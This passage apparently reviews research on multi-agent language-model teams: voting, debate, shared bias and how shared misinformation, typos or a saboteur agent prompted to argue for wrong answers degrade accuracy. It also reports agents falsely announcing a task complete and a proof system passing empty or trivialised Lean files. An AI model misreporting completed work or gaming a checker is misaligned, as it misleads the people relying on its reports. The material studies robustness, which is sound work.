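Adding agents made it much more likely that at least one was right, but barely increased how often the team's vote was correct. Copies of one model tend to give the same answer, and adding more of them only makes the vote more likely to pick the answer the model gives most often. Fortuna and Bertalanič used the spread of answers to each question to predict the vote's accuracy to within half a percentage point on average.

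Teams gained much more on mathematics when each agent could read the others' answers and revise its own. A correct calculation has steps that another agent can check. In one GSM8K problem, a house is at 12 degrees, each log on the fire adds 5 degrees, and the temperature has to reach 32. Both agents first answered six logs, but one had calculated 20 / 5 = 4 in its explanation. After reading that explanation, both changed their answer to four.

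This example also shows why the gain can't be credited entirely to teamwork. The prompts required agents to state an answer before explaining it, so revision gave them their first chance to use their own reasoning. On GSM8K, the gain was 26.5 points with one teammate and 26.6 points with 29 teammates. A single agent with five times the token budget gained 12.4 points. The experiment didn't test agents revising alone, so the size of the teammates' contribution is unknown.

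### Why averaged estimates stall

Neither averaging nor revision helped much on the Fermi problems. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. For each question, they separated the bias common to all of a model's answers from the scatter around it. The bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error, so even an infinite team of copies could remove only about 13%.

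The bias varies by question, making answers too high on some and too low on others. If *b* in the formula is a single overall bias, this variation appears as a high correlation between agents. When each question has its own *b* instead, the remaining errors of copies of a model are almost independent. Both versions describe the same shared error, which adding more agents does not remove.

Some of the reference answers were implausible, including one that gave a person 2 × 10⁹⁰ ancestors. Without the 27% of questions where the models' typical estimate differed from the reference by more than a factor of 1,000, the bias still accounted for 82% of the squared error.

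One question was how long a line the people of Australia would form if they joined hands. The reference answer is 45.7 million metres. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B each multiplied the population by an arm span, which gives roughly 40 million. But four reported about a tenth of what their own calculations gave, between 2.5 and 4 million. The fifth answered 25 million, the closest estimate. The team's geometric mean, which averages the powers of ten, was about 4.5 million.

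Fortuna and Bertalanič drew one case at random from 115 in which the team's first estimates were close together but their average was off by more than a factor of ten. After reading the others' estimates, the fifth agent divided its result by ten and changed its answer to 4 million because most of its peers were near that figure, even though its prompt had said that consensus was not the goal.

### Attempts to reduce the shared bias

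*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) repeated the Fermi experiment with 15 models of up to 72 billion parameters and partly different prompts. A team of 30 copies had a median error only 1.7% lower than a single agent's. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the bias on each question almost unchanged. Agents that revised their answers without seeing their peers' answers improved by at least as much. Agreement after a debate therefore did not indicate that the estimate had become more accurate.

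They also tried to change the estimates themselves:

| Change | Effect on the team's error |
|---|---|
| More random sampling | About 1% at most |
| A different solution template for each agent | 4.6% lower, but not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Agents list factors and a calculator multiplies them | Much higher |
| Skipping one of the model's layers | About 11% lower, in one model on 150 questions |
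| Mixing five models of similar accuracy | 6.6% lower than the average of their separate teams |
| Correcting estimates using questions with known answers | 4.3% below a single agent's error, compared with 1.5% without the correction |

With the calculator, the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The agents' main problem was choosing wrong factors, not doing the arithmetic, and multiplying several wrong factors can produce an answer further off than a direct guess. Mixing models cancelled some of the bias, but no mixture beat a team made only of the most accurate model.

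The correction from known answers removed a model's general tendency to guess too high or too low. It could not remove the bias on each question, because the same estimate can be too high for one question and too low for another. Removing that bias would take information about the question itself, such as a looked-up figure for each factor. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave agents only a fixed list of constants, together with the calculator, and the error rose further.

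## When the same interference reaches every agent

Copies of a model erred together on the Fermi problems because the model itself was biased. Interference in a text that all the agents read can also make a team err together, even when its model could have answered correctly without it.

Agreement between agents is then much weaker evidence that an answer is right. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time on questions with two options, about one unanimous answer in a thousand is wrong. In the earlier example, where a common cause misleads all five agents in 10% of cases, about one unanimous answer in six is wrong.

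### How interference becomes shared

Several agents receive the same interference when software copies one text into their prompts. This commonly happens in four ways, which differ in where the correct information might still be available.

| Route | Example in the shop team | Where the correct information may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | The request omits the rule on cancelled orders | With the user |
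| Copied system prompt | One template says that all amounts are in cents | In the order data |
| Retrieved document | Every agent reads an outdated page on refunds | In newer documents |
| Early message | The planner's plan leaves out a rule | In the original request |

A fault in a copied system prompt lasts longest, because it recurs in every new task and every agent created from the same template. An early message is the easiest of the four to check. An error in it starts with one agent and spreads only when the software sends the message to the whole team, and teammates who also have the original request can compare the message with it.

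### Typos and punctuation marks in the question

In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested the first route. They damaged mathematics questions and gave them to teams of 1 to 25 agents. Each team used copies of one model, which answered independently, and adopted the most common answer. The experiment covered six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of problems, from simple arithmetic to competition mathematics.

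One kind of damage inserted random punctuation marks equal to 10%, 30% or 50% of the question's length. Another imitated typing errors, such as doubled or missing letters, in important words in the question. A third replaced words with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Question | 1 agent | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 68.8 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
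| Punctuation, 10% | 67.2 | 74.1 | 76.9 |
| Punctuation, 50% | 65.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 |
| Keyboard slips | 66.9 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| Wikipedia misspellings | 60.6 | 67.4 | 70.2 |

On average, voting among five agents did not close the accuracy gap between undamaged and damaged questions. For light punctuation, the gap was 1.6 points with one agent and 1.9 points with five. For Wikipedia misspellings, it was 8.2 and 8.6 points. Alavi and colleagues write that with five agents, the loss from light punctuation becomes negligible for most models, but the average loss was already small with one agent. Five agents reading lightly punctuated questions did score higher than a single agent reading undamaged ones, 74.1% to 68.8%, but five agents also do better than one on undamaged questions.

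The recovery rate therefore depends heavily on which clean score is used. Measured against a single agent's clean score, five agents recover (67.4 − 60.6) / (68.8 − 60.6), or 83%, of the loss from misspellings. Measured against the score of five agents that read the undamaged question, they recover none of the loss.

Voting erased the effect of light punctuation in some cases. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, light punctuation lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 0.7 points when it answered alone but did not lower it in a team of 25. Misspellings lowered the score by 12.5 points when the model answered alone and by 9.7 points in the team.

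A larger model helped more than extra copies of a small one. Averaged over the four problem sets, misspellings lowered the score of a single Qwen3-4B agent by 10.7 points and that of a single Qwen3-14B agent by 6.0. The smaller Gemma 3 model lost 12.0 points and the larger one lost 7.0.

### Random and systematic failures

Extra punctuation leaves the words of a question intact but can cause random failures, where an agent loses track of the problem in one attempt and solves it in the next. A misspelling can cause systematic failures, because it can change what the question seems to mean. Every copy of the agent reads the same words, so many may misread the question in the same way.

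In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. In the damaged version, she "bakes muffins por heir friends every days Width four". The model treated four as the number of muffins, subtracted only the three eggs, and answered $26.

A simple calculation shows what voting does to each kind of failure. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, and each agent has the same chance of choosing the right one:

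| Chance that one agent is right | Chance that a vote of 25 is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 99.9% |
| 70% | 98% |
| 40% | 15% |

If interference lowers each agent's chance of answering correctly from 90% to 70%, the accuracy of a team of 25 that votes falls by only about two points. If it lowers each agent's chance from 70% to 40%, the team's accuracy falls by 83 points. Voting nearly erases the damage while the right answer is still the most common one, but magnifies it once a wrong answer becomes more common. Over a large set of questions, these two effects can roughly cancel, which would explain why the average gaps hardly changed.

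Alavi and colleagues also attribute the constant gap to repeatable errors, but they did not separate the correlation between the agents' errors from the benefit of voting, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. The misspellings were much denser than in most people's typing, affecting nearly every clause of the question about the ducks, so an occasional typo should do less harm.

### A false passage for one, two or three agents

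In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave the same false passage to none, one, two or all of the agents in teams of three. They call the teams benign because no agent was told to deceive the others. The passage appeared in an agent's role description as information the agent had, with no hint that it might be false. When only some agents received it, the software picked them at random for each question.

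The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. They answered questions from ETHICS (moral judgments), WinoGrande (common sense) and ComplexWebQuestions (facts that take several steps to find). In one question, they had to name the neighbour of Vietnam with the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the passage describes a country with the code 856, which is the code for Laos.

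A false passage about the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Text unrelated to the question, whether true, false or empty filler, changed accuracy by at most 6 points in all but one case. A shared document therefore does the most harm when it is wrong and on topic. For the team experiments, Becker and colleagues kept only passages that two LLM judges had confirmed as misleading, so the results describe effective misinformation more than typical misinformation.

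Each team's baseline was a majority vote among three independent answers from the same model, so the comparison measures what discussion adds. The number of these answers that came from prompts with the false passage matched the number of team members who saw it. The teams also decided by vote, after at least three rounds of debate. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models.

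| Questions and method | None misinformed | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, debate | 88.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 | 43.5 |
| ETHICS, independent answers | 88.3 | 85.9 | 37.4 | 27.5 |
| WinoGrande, debate | 85.2 | 74.5 | 59.7 | 48.5 |
| WinoGrande, independent answers | 83.8 | 80.0 | 53.4 | 45.8 |
| ComplexWebQuestions, debate | 51.0 | 45.0 | 36.1 | 31.4 |
| ComplexWebQuestions, independent answers | 50.3 | 46.0 | 25.5 | 19.7 |

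With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than independent answers, and on ETHICS it was 7 to 12 points worse with every model. The two uninformed agents outnumber the misinformed one in a simple vote, but in a debate they sometimes adopt its answer, as receivers in other experiments deferred to one mistaken teammate.

The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed, but it disagreed more often. Teammates who disagreed with it adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0% to 17%).

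When all three agents had read the passage, debate did better than independent answers in every combination of model and task except Llama on WinoGrande. The passage didn't mislead every agent every time, so an agent that still had the right answer could argue for it. Debate recovered 26% of the loss on ETHICS, 7% on WinoGrande and 38% on ComplexWebQuestions, measured against the vote among uninformed answers. But these teams still scored 16 to 45 points below a single uninformed agent. On ETHICS, which has two answer choices, they did worse than random guessing.

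Teammates may not account for all of this recovery, because the debating agents had several turns to reconsider, and Becker and colleagues did not test agents revising alone. The passage also appeared in a different part of the prompt.

### A sceptical instruction and a verifier

Becker and colleagues then added one sentence to every agent's task, saying that any extra information might be wrong and that agents should check it against the task and their own knowledge. When all three agents had read the false passage, the added sentence clearly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the team voted. The gain reached 28 points when the last speaker's answer counted as the team's.

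When the passage was true or there was no passage, the instruction changed accuracy by −6 to +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. A developer could therefore use the instruction without knowing whether the shared documents are reliable.

A similar sentence had almost no effect in UnCoBench, where the main agent could not have known from its training whether Marcus Vance had passed his background check. Becker and colleagues' sentence pointed to a particular part of the prompt, and many of their questions drew on common sense that the models already had. Such an instruction is also unlikely to help when a rule is missing, because the prompt contains no false statement to doubt.

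Adding a verifier agent never raised accuracy. The verifier read the discussion before the vote and listed every claim that the task text did not support, noting whether each seemed plausible. Adding it changed 2% to 25% of final answers, and on ETHICS it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM.

Becker and colleagues point out that the verifier's report arrived after the agents had stated their solutions. Its instructions may also have been a problem, since they made it list true background knowledge along with false claims. The researchers tested the verifier only in teams with one misinformed agent, so how well it works when every agent has the false passage is unknown.

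### When debate makes shared errors worse

In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three different models read the same misleading evidence and then debated questions about medical research and software security. The share of teams with a wrong answer rose from 50.0% before the debate to 59.5% after it. The researchers chose equal numbers of teams that began with right and wrong answers, so the 50.0% is not a natural error rate.

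During the debate, 23.7% of the correct teams switched to a wrong answer, while only 4.7% of the wrong teams recovered:

error after debate = 0.5 × 23.7% + 0.5 × 95.3% = 59.5%

At these rates, debate would reduce errors only if fewer than about 17% of teams (4.7 / (4.7 + 23.7)) were right at the start. Hu and colleagues suggest, as a plausible explanation, that the agents reinforced one another's reading of the evidence without adding independent grounds for it. Using three different models did not prevent the loss.

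Debate helped most of Becker and colleagues' fully misinformed teams. They had more errors to correct, since only 27.5% of the independent votes on ETHICS were right, but that can't fully explain the improvement, because debate would have made even those teams worse at the switching rates in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps agents reject a false claim about everyday life more easily than a misleading reading of a medical study.

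### False locations in a simulated home

Teams seem to cope better with shared false information when they can check it against their surroundings. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents household chores in a simulator, such as finding a magazine, a toy and two remote controls and putting them on the coffee table. Each agent saw the rooms from its own position and started with a list of places where each object might be.

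In one condition, the researchers made the list of locations 30% longer by adding false ones. In another, they removed all the locations. A pair of agents had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so any gain had to come from using the steps better. The table shows the percentage of 96 tasks completed by one agent and by two.

| Model | Correct list | False locations added | No locations |
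|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6 → 91.7 | 76.0 → 82.3 | 32.3 → 34.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3 → 75.0 | 54.2 → 69.8 | 21.9 → 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.4 → 88.5 | 78.1 → 81.3 | 29.2 → 29.2 |

A second agent raised the success rate by 3 to 16 points when the list contained false locations. Liu and colleagues conclude that collaboration makes agents more robust to misleading information, but a second agent also helped when the list was correct. With a second agent, the loss caused by the false locations fell from 14.6 to 9.4 points for GPT-5-mini, stayed at 7.3 for Qwen3.5-9B, and rose from 4.2 to 5.2 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

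The paper also reports higher scores for the two Qwen pairs with a correct list, 80.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 93.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. By those figures, the pairs lost 10.4 and 12.5 points to the false locations, considerably more than single agents did. As with the typos, adding agents raised scores but did not reliably reduce the number of points lost to interference.

Both agents almost certainly received the same false locations. Liu and colleagues don't say so outright, but in their formulas the whole team shares one set of starting information, while each agent has its own observations and action history.

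The teams may have succeeded because agents could check locations themselves. The interference added false locations without deleting the true ones, so an agent that found an empty shelf could try the next place on the list. In a debate, nothing in an agent's surroundings shows it that a passage is false.

But looking is not enough by itself. Without a list, the agents completed at most about a third of the tasks, even in pairs. They could check a place on the list but were poor at searching a whole home. Much of their success with a list probably came from its correct entries.

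With a correct list, adding a second agent helped little unless the two could communicate. Qwen3-VL-32B pairs completed 80.2% of tasks with communication and 58.3% without it, the same score as a single agent. Qwen3.5-9B pairs fell from 93.8% to 86.5% without communication, about one point above a single agent. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this test with false locations, so it is unclear whether the agents warned each other about empty shelves or just divided the work better.

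False messages can also stop agents from searching for an object they still need. In one run, an agent picked up a bowl, mistook it for a wineglass and told its teammates that it had the glass. They turned to other objects, and nobody fetched the real wineglass. In 1.0% to 1.5% of runs, an agent wrongly announced that the whole task was complete, and none of those runs succeeded.

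## Making the checks independent of the error

If the user's request never mentions cancelled orders, the shop team's planner, coder and tester can all follow their prompts and still deliver a function that wrongly returns 30. A checker can catch such an error only if it relies on something the interference hasn't affected. Developers can arrange this in four main ways, each of which removes a different shared cause of error.

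| Change to the checker | Shared cause it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | Mistakes typical of one model | Faults in a common prompt or document |
| A separately written prompt | Faults in a copied template or a teammate's message | Faults in the request behind both prompts |
| Separate evidence | Faults in a common document | Misreadings typical of the model |
| A test outside the model | Misjudging whether the output works | A wrong idea of what the output should be |

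### Different models

Two models can correct each other only where they make different mistakes. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, had models decide whether responses by GPT-4 and Llama-2 contained an error. They calculated how many mistakes a pair would avoid if a perfect judge picked the right verdict whenever either model reached it. Pairing Llama-2 with Llama-3.1 would have removed few or none of the better model's mistakes, while pairing GPT-4 with Llama-2 would have removed more than 30%.

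Real judges do worse, partly because debaters can mislead them. In competitive debates, where each model had to win, debaters misread the requirements, overstated their confidence and argued about side issues. The researchers' own protocol, ColMAD, asks the models to collaborate:

1. Each model gives a verdict alone. If they agree, the team adopts it without a debate.
2. If they disagree, each looks for points the other missed, quotes its evidence and names a way its own argument could fail.
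3. A program marks which quotations really occur in the text.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides.

The table shows average scores over ten runs. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Pair | First model alone | Second model alone | Competitive debate | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 77.3 | 62.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 62.4 | 42.9 | 79.4 |
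| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 62.4 | 60.8 | 79.8 |

The weaker Mistral Small raised Llama's score by 2.5 points but lowered GPT-4o-mini's by 1.5. In a separate run, two copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 80.9 with ColMAD, while one copy alone scored 82.2, so ColMAD seems to need different models.

These gains are hard to interpret because the score, F2, gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms. About 62% of the GPT-4 responses contained an error, so a checker that flagged every response would score about 89, more than any of these teams. Part of ColMAD's gain may come from flagging more responses. Its first step also lets through any error that both models make, the kind that shared interference tends to cause.

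### One member that argues for a wrong answer

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) used problems with definite answers, which makes its results easier to interpret. Three agents answered each problem, then revised their answers four times after reading one another's. In the first team, all three agents ran on the same model. In the second, one of them was replaced by an agent running on a different model, and in the third, that replacement was also prompted to argue for a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the agents running on the original model before and after the debate.

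| Original model and replacement | No replacement | Honest replacement | Saboteur as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-OSS-120B | 44.3 → 41.8 | 43.8 → 71.1 | 43.7 → 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B | 75.8 → 74.8 | 75.9 → 81.4 | 76.5 → 74.5 |
| Llama 1B, Gemma 2B | 41.8 → 40.1 | 42.5 → 43.7 | 42.2 → 33.2 |

The first two rows cover competition mathematics, and the last covers school mathematics. When the Llama-3.1-70B agents changed an answer in the first revision, the new answer was wrong 89% of the time in the single-model team, 35% with an honest GPT-OSS-120B and 90% with the saboteur. These percentages include changes from one wrong answer to another.

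GPT-OSS-120B is probably much better at these problems than Llama-3.1-70B, so being a stronger model may matter as much as being a different one. None of the teams separates these two effects.

Whether to add an outside model depends on how likely it is to be a saboteur. An honest GPT-OSS-120B raises the Llama agents' final accuracy by 29.3 points and a sabotaged one lowers it by 20.0, so adding it raises expected accuracy if the chance of sabotage is below 29.3 / (29.3 + 20.0), or 59%. The same calculation gives 96% for GPT-4.1 and 34% for Llama 1B. Nilayam and colleagues report limits of 98%, 88% and 77%, but they use only the share of changed answers that were wrong, which leaves out how many answers changed.

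They also tested teams of one saboteur and two healthy agents, all running on the same model, and then replaced one of the healthy agents with GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows how often at least one healthy agent ended with a wrong answer on questions that all the healthy agents had right at first.

| Team | No saboteur | Saboteur | Saboteur and GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
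| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

GPT-4.1 withstood the saboteur in mathematics without help, but not in science. The mixed teams did better in all three settings. Part of the improvement comes from GPT-OSS-120B being one of the two healthy agents in the last column.

### Separately written prompts

Giving copies of a model different personas does little to make them independent. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested teams of 23 open models with personas such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.3 points on three benchmarks, compared with no personas. The most varied sets of personas recovered part of the loss, but greater variety did not make the agents' first answers disagree more often. A persona adds no facts, and every agent still runs on the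 same model.

Keeping a teammate's possibly faulty work out of the checker's prompt helps more. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected programs that ran but returned wrong results, and had the same models write tests for them. The tests exposed about 14% of the faults when written after the faulty code and 25% when written before it. Step-by-step reasoning made no difference. In the shop team, the tester should therefore write its tests from the specification before it reads the coder's summary.

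Even then, the tests missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had kept only faults that are hard to expose, so tests may catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. But a model that misread the task when writing the code may also misread it when writing the tests, even if it gets a separate prompt for them.

### Separate evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that agents who have all read the same text cannot supply one another with facts missing from it. Let Y be the correct answer, X the text that every agent receives, E any further evidence that individual agents hold, and M their messages. Then:

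I(Y; M | X) ≤ I(Y; E | X)

Here I(Y; M | X) measures how much the messages reduce uncertainty about the answer once X is known. Agents produce their messages from X, E and random choices, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than X and E do. If E adds no information about the answer beyond X, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too.

The proof concerns information, so agents with identical prompts can still find mistakes in one another's reasoning. They could also guess that a shop wants to exclude cancelled orders, but they can't establish through discussion whether this particular shop does. An agent with access to the shop's accounting rules could look it up.

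Sometimes each agent's evidence helps only when combined with everyone else's. Suppose three agents each see a different one of three coins and must determine whether the number of heads is odd. Two agents who pool what they know still can't answer, but all three together can.

Giving agents separate evidence is also not enough, because they have to pass on the right facts and combine them. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, agents debated with the evidence divided among them. They did better than a pool of independent answers that used less compute, but worse than both a control with mismatched content and random guessing among four options.

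### Running code and checking proofs

The shop's function returns 30 when it is run, whatever the agents say about the code, so running it avoids relying on their judgment of what the code does. But a test also needs the expected result, 15, which has to come from a specification that includes the missing line.

Formal proof checking has the same limit. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a program checks every step. This check can rule out gaps in an argument, but not mistakes in translating the original claim into Lean. As *FaithSieve* (2026) explains, a translation can drop an assumption, reverse an implication or replace the claim with one that is easier to prove.

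*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an automated translation system in which each new safeguard stopped one kind of failure but let another through. In the first run, all five files were empty, and Lean accepted them because an empty file contains no errors. After the researchers required some content, one file defined a concept from number theory as "True". The next had a correct definition but no theorem, and a later one stated only half the theorem.

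Another review by a model may not find such mistakes. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three false statements that survived several rounds of the AI system's own review. The agent kept reporting that its Lean proof was unfinished, which was a clue, but it responded by restructuring the proof. A person found the errors by constructing counterexamples. The paper recommends having a person review every statement before the proof begins, and rechecking the statement if its proof stays unfinished.

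Some errors are already in the source, and a faithful translation preserves them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists original texts that clearly don't say what their authors meant, as well as typos repeated through the mathematical literature.

### Three reviewers and no formal checker

A team working on an open problem in mathematics may have no formal version to check. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) studied such a system as it searched for a proof about error-correcting codes. Its only reviewers were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a proof passed only if all three approved it. In three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694, 12 attempts reached the reviewers and none passed.

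In 10 of the 12 cases, the Claude reviewer returned an error or a reply the software couldn't read, and the system recorded each of these as a rejection. Even a correct proof would have failed, and nothing in the output distinguished these rejections from a strict reviewer's.

Using different models did prevent some false announcements. Gemini approved three attempts that claimed to solve the problem, but GPT-5.4 rejected them. With Gemini as the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution each time. No expert examined these attempts, and Xu and colleagues didn't test whether a second review by the same model would also have stopped them.

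The reviews then became a source of interference. The system extracted mathematical statements from proofs and reviews and stored them in a library for later agents. Of the 93 statements it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One reviewer had pointed out that a calculation gives 4/9, not 5/8, and the system stored this correction as an established result, without the argument it refuted. Of the 1,469 answers that later agents received from the library, 174 cited at least one statement from these reviews. The study did not measure whether this caused further errors.

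Xu and colleagues suggest recording a missing review separately from a rejection, and labelling statements that come from a refutation. Both would be simple changes to the software around the models.

### More roles or a larger model

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using more computation on the same evidence. For each of 300 claims, every system received the same passages, which mixed fact-checkers' notes on that claim with notes on other claims. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

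The Tribunal is a system with several roles. Two agents propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes without seeing the proposer's interpretation. The program accepts a quotation only if the auditor's interpretation matches the proposer's, and the Tribunal abstains if no quotation is accepted.

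| System | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One Qwen 3.5 9B judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five 9B readings | 196 | 18,678 |
| 9B Tribunal | 164 | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, overruled when the Tribunal decides | 195 | about 21,000 |
| One Qwen 3.5 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 |
| One Gemma 4 31B judge | 157 | 3,909 |

Asking the small model five times worked at least as well as adding roles or using a larger model. The Tribunal did poorly alone because it abstained on 132 claims, but it helped when its verdicts were used only to replace the judge's.

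The larger judges also declined to decide more often. The 27B model answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B model. The researchers developed the prompts with the 9B model and switched off reasoning, so the result shows only that a larger model isn't automatically a better checker.

Using judges from different developers didn't guarantee different errors either. The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two Qwen judges were both wrong on 88 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 65. Using Gemma as the auditor for 27B Qwen proposers did not make the Tribunal's errors more independent of the 27B judge's errors.

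When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant notes, the 9B Tribunal still gave a verdict on 38 claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The Tribunal marked it as refuted, citing a note about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was real, but no step checked whether it was about the same subject as the claim.

### Spending the same budget on one model

Developers could instead spend a checker's budget on a stronger model or on more answers from the one they have. This is a serious objection, because debate costs more than the number of answers suggests. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, a debate uses as many tokens as this number of independent answers:

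KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call, with the prompt making up the rest. The first term counts the answers in the debate, and the second counts the teammates' messages that agents read after the first round. If r is one half, three agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 9 + 6 = 15 independent answers.

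Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies. A team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did no better than repeated sampling. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that voting did as well as debate when both used the same number of answers. In teams of copies, three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4%, while a vote among nine independent answers averaged 84.8% with less than a third of the tokens. When the teams combined three different models, debate scored 88.4% and a vote among nine answers from the same models scored 89.4%. Agents did correct one another during debate, with mixed teams overturning 63.7% of initial majorities that were wrong and teams of copies overturning 42.9%.

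Debate scored below the vote partly because of accidental interference. Some transcripts had exceeded the models' context windows without warning, and fixing this brought debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to about level with it.

Mixing different models can still help when they only vote, without discussion. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that teams combining three small models did better than teams using the same number of calls on more copies of one model. ColMAD is an exception, where discussion did better than voting. A vote between its two models levelled off at a score of about 82, even with 28 calls, while ColMAD reached about 86 in one run. Its average over ten runs was 83.5, which suggests a smaller lead.

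But most of these comparisons used sound prompts. If the coder's prompt lacks the line about cancelled orders, 15 more answers from that prompt will mostly repeat the mistake, and switching to a stronger model would not supply the missing rule. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment by Tran and Kiela in which multi-agent designs caught up with a single agent on an equal budget only when the context was heavily corrupted. A checker with separate grounds for its judgment is therefore a better use of the budget than repeated sampling when errors come from interference, though repeated sampling is better for random mistakes.

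### When a weaker checker is worth adding

A weak checker can help if it is right where the main agent is wrong and the team can tell which one to trust. Suppose a main agent answers 100 two-option questions, and a checker is right 60% of the time, whether or not the main agent is right. When they disagree, a third step, such as a test or a judge, decides between them.

| Main agent's prompt | Main agent right | Both right | They disagree | Decision accuracy needed |
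|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 | 48 | 44 | Above 73% |
| Damaged | 30 | 18 | 54 | Above 22% |

With an intact prompt, the main agent is right in 32 of the 44 disagreements, so the checker helps only if the third step is right in more than 32 of them. With a damaged prompt, even settling disagreements by coin toss would raise the number of correct answers from 30 to 45. This benefit shrinks if the same interference affects the checker.

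The fact-checking results fit this pattern. The largest gain came from letting a Tribunal with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor overrule the 27B judge. This corrected 37 wrong verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong, raising the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 186. But the 9B judge alone also reached 186 at much lower cost, so a developer should test the proposed checker as a replacement before using both.

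A weak model is safest when it can raise objections but not settle them. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning judged only 99 claims correctly, but it did no visible harm when it proposed quotations for a Gemma auditor to examine. In the shop team, a small model could read the original request and suggest orders to test, as long as another agent runs the function and compares the result with the specification before anyone changes the code.
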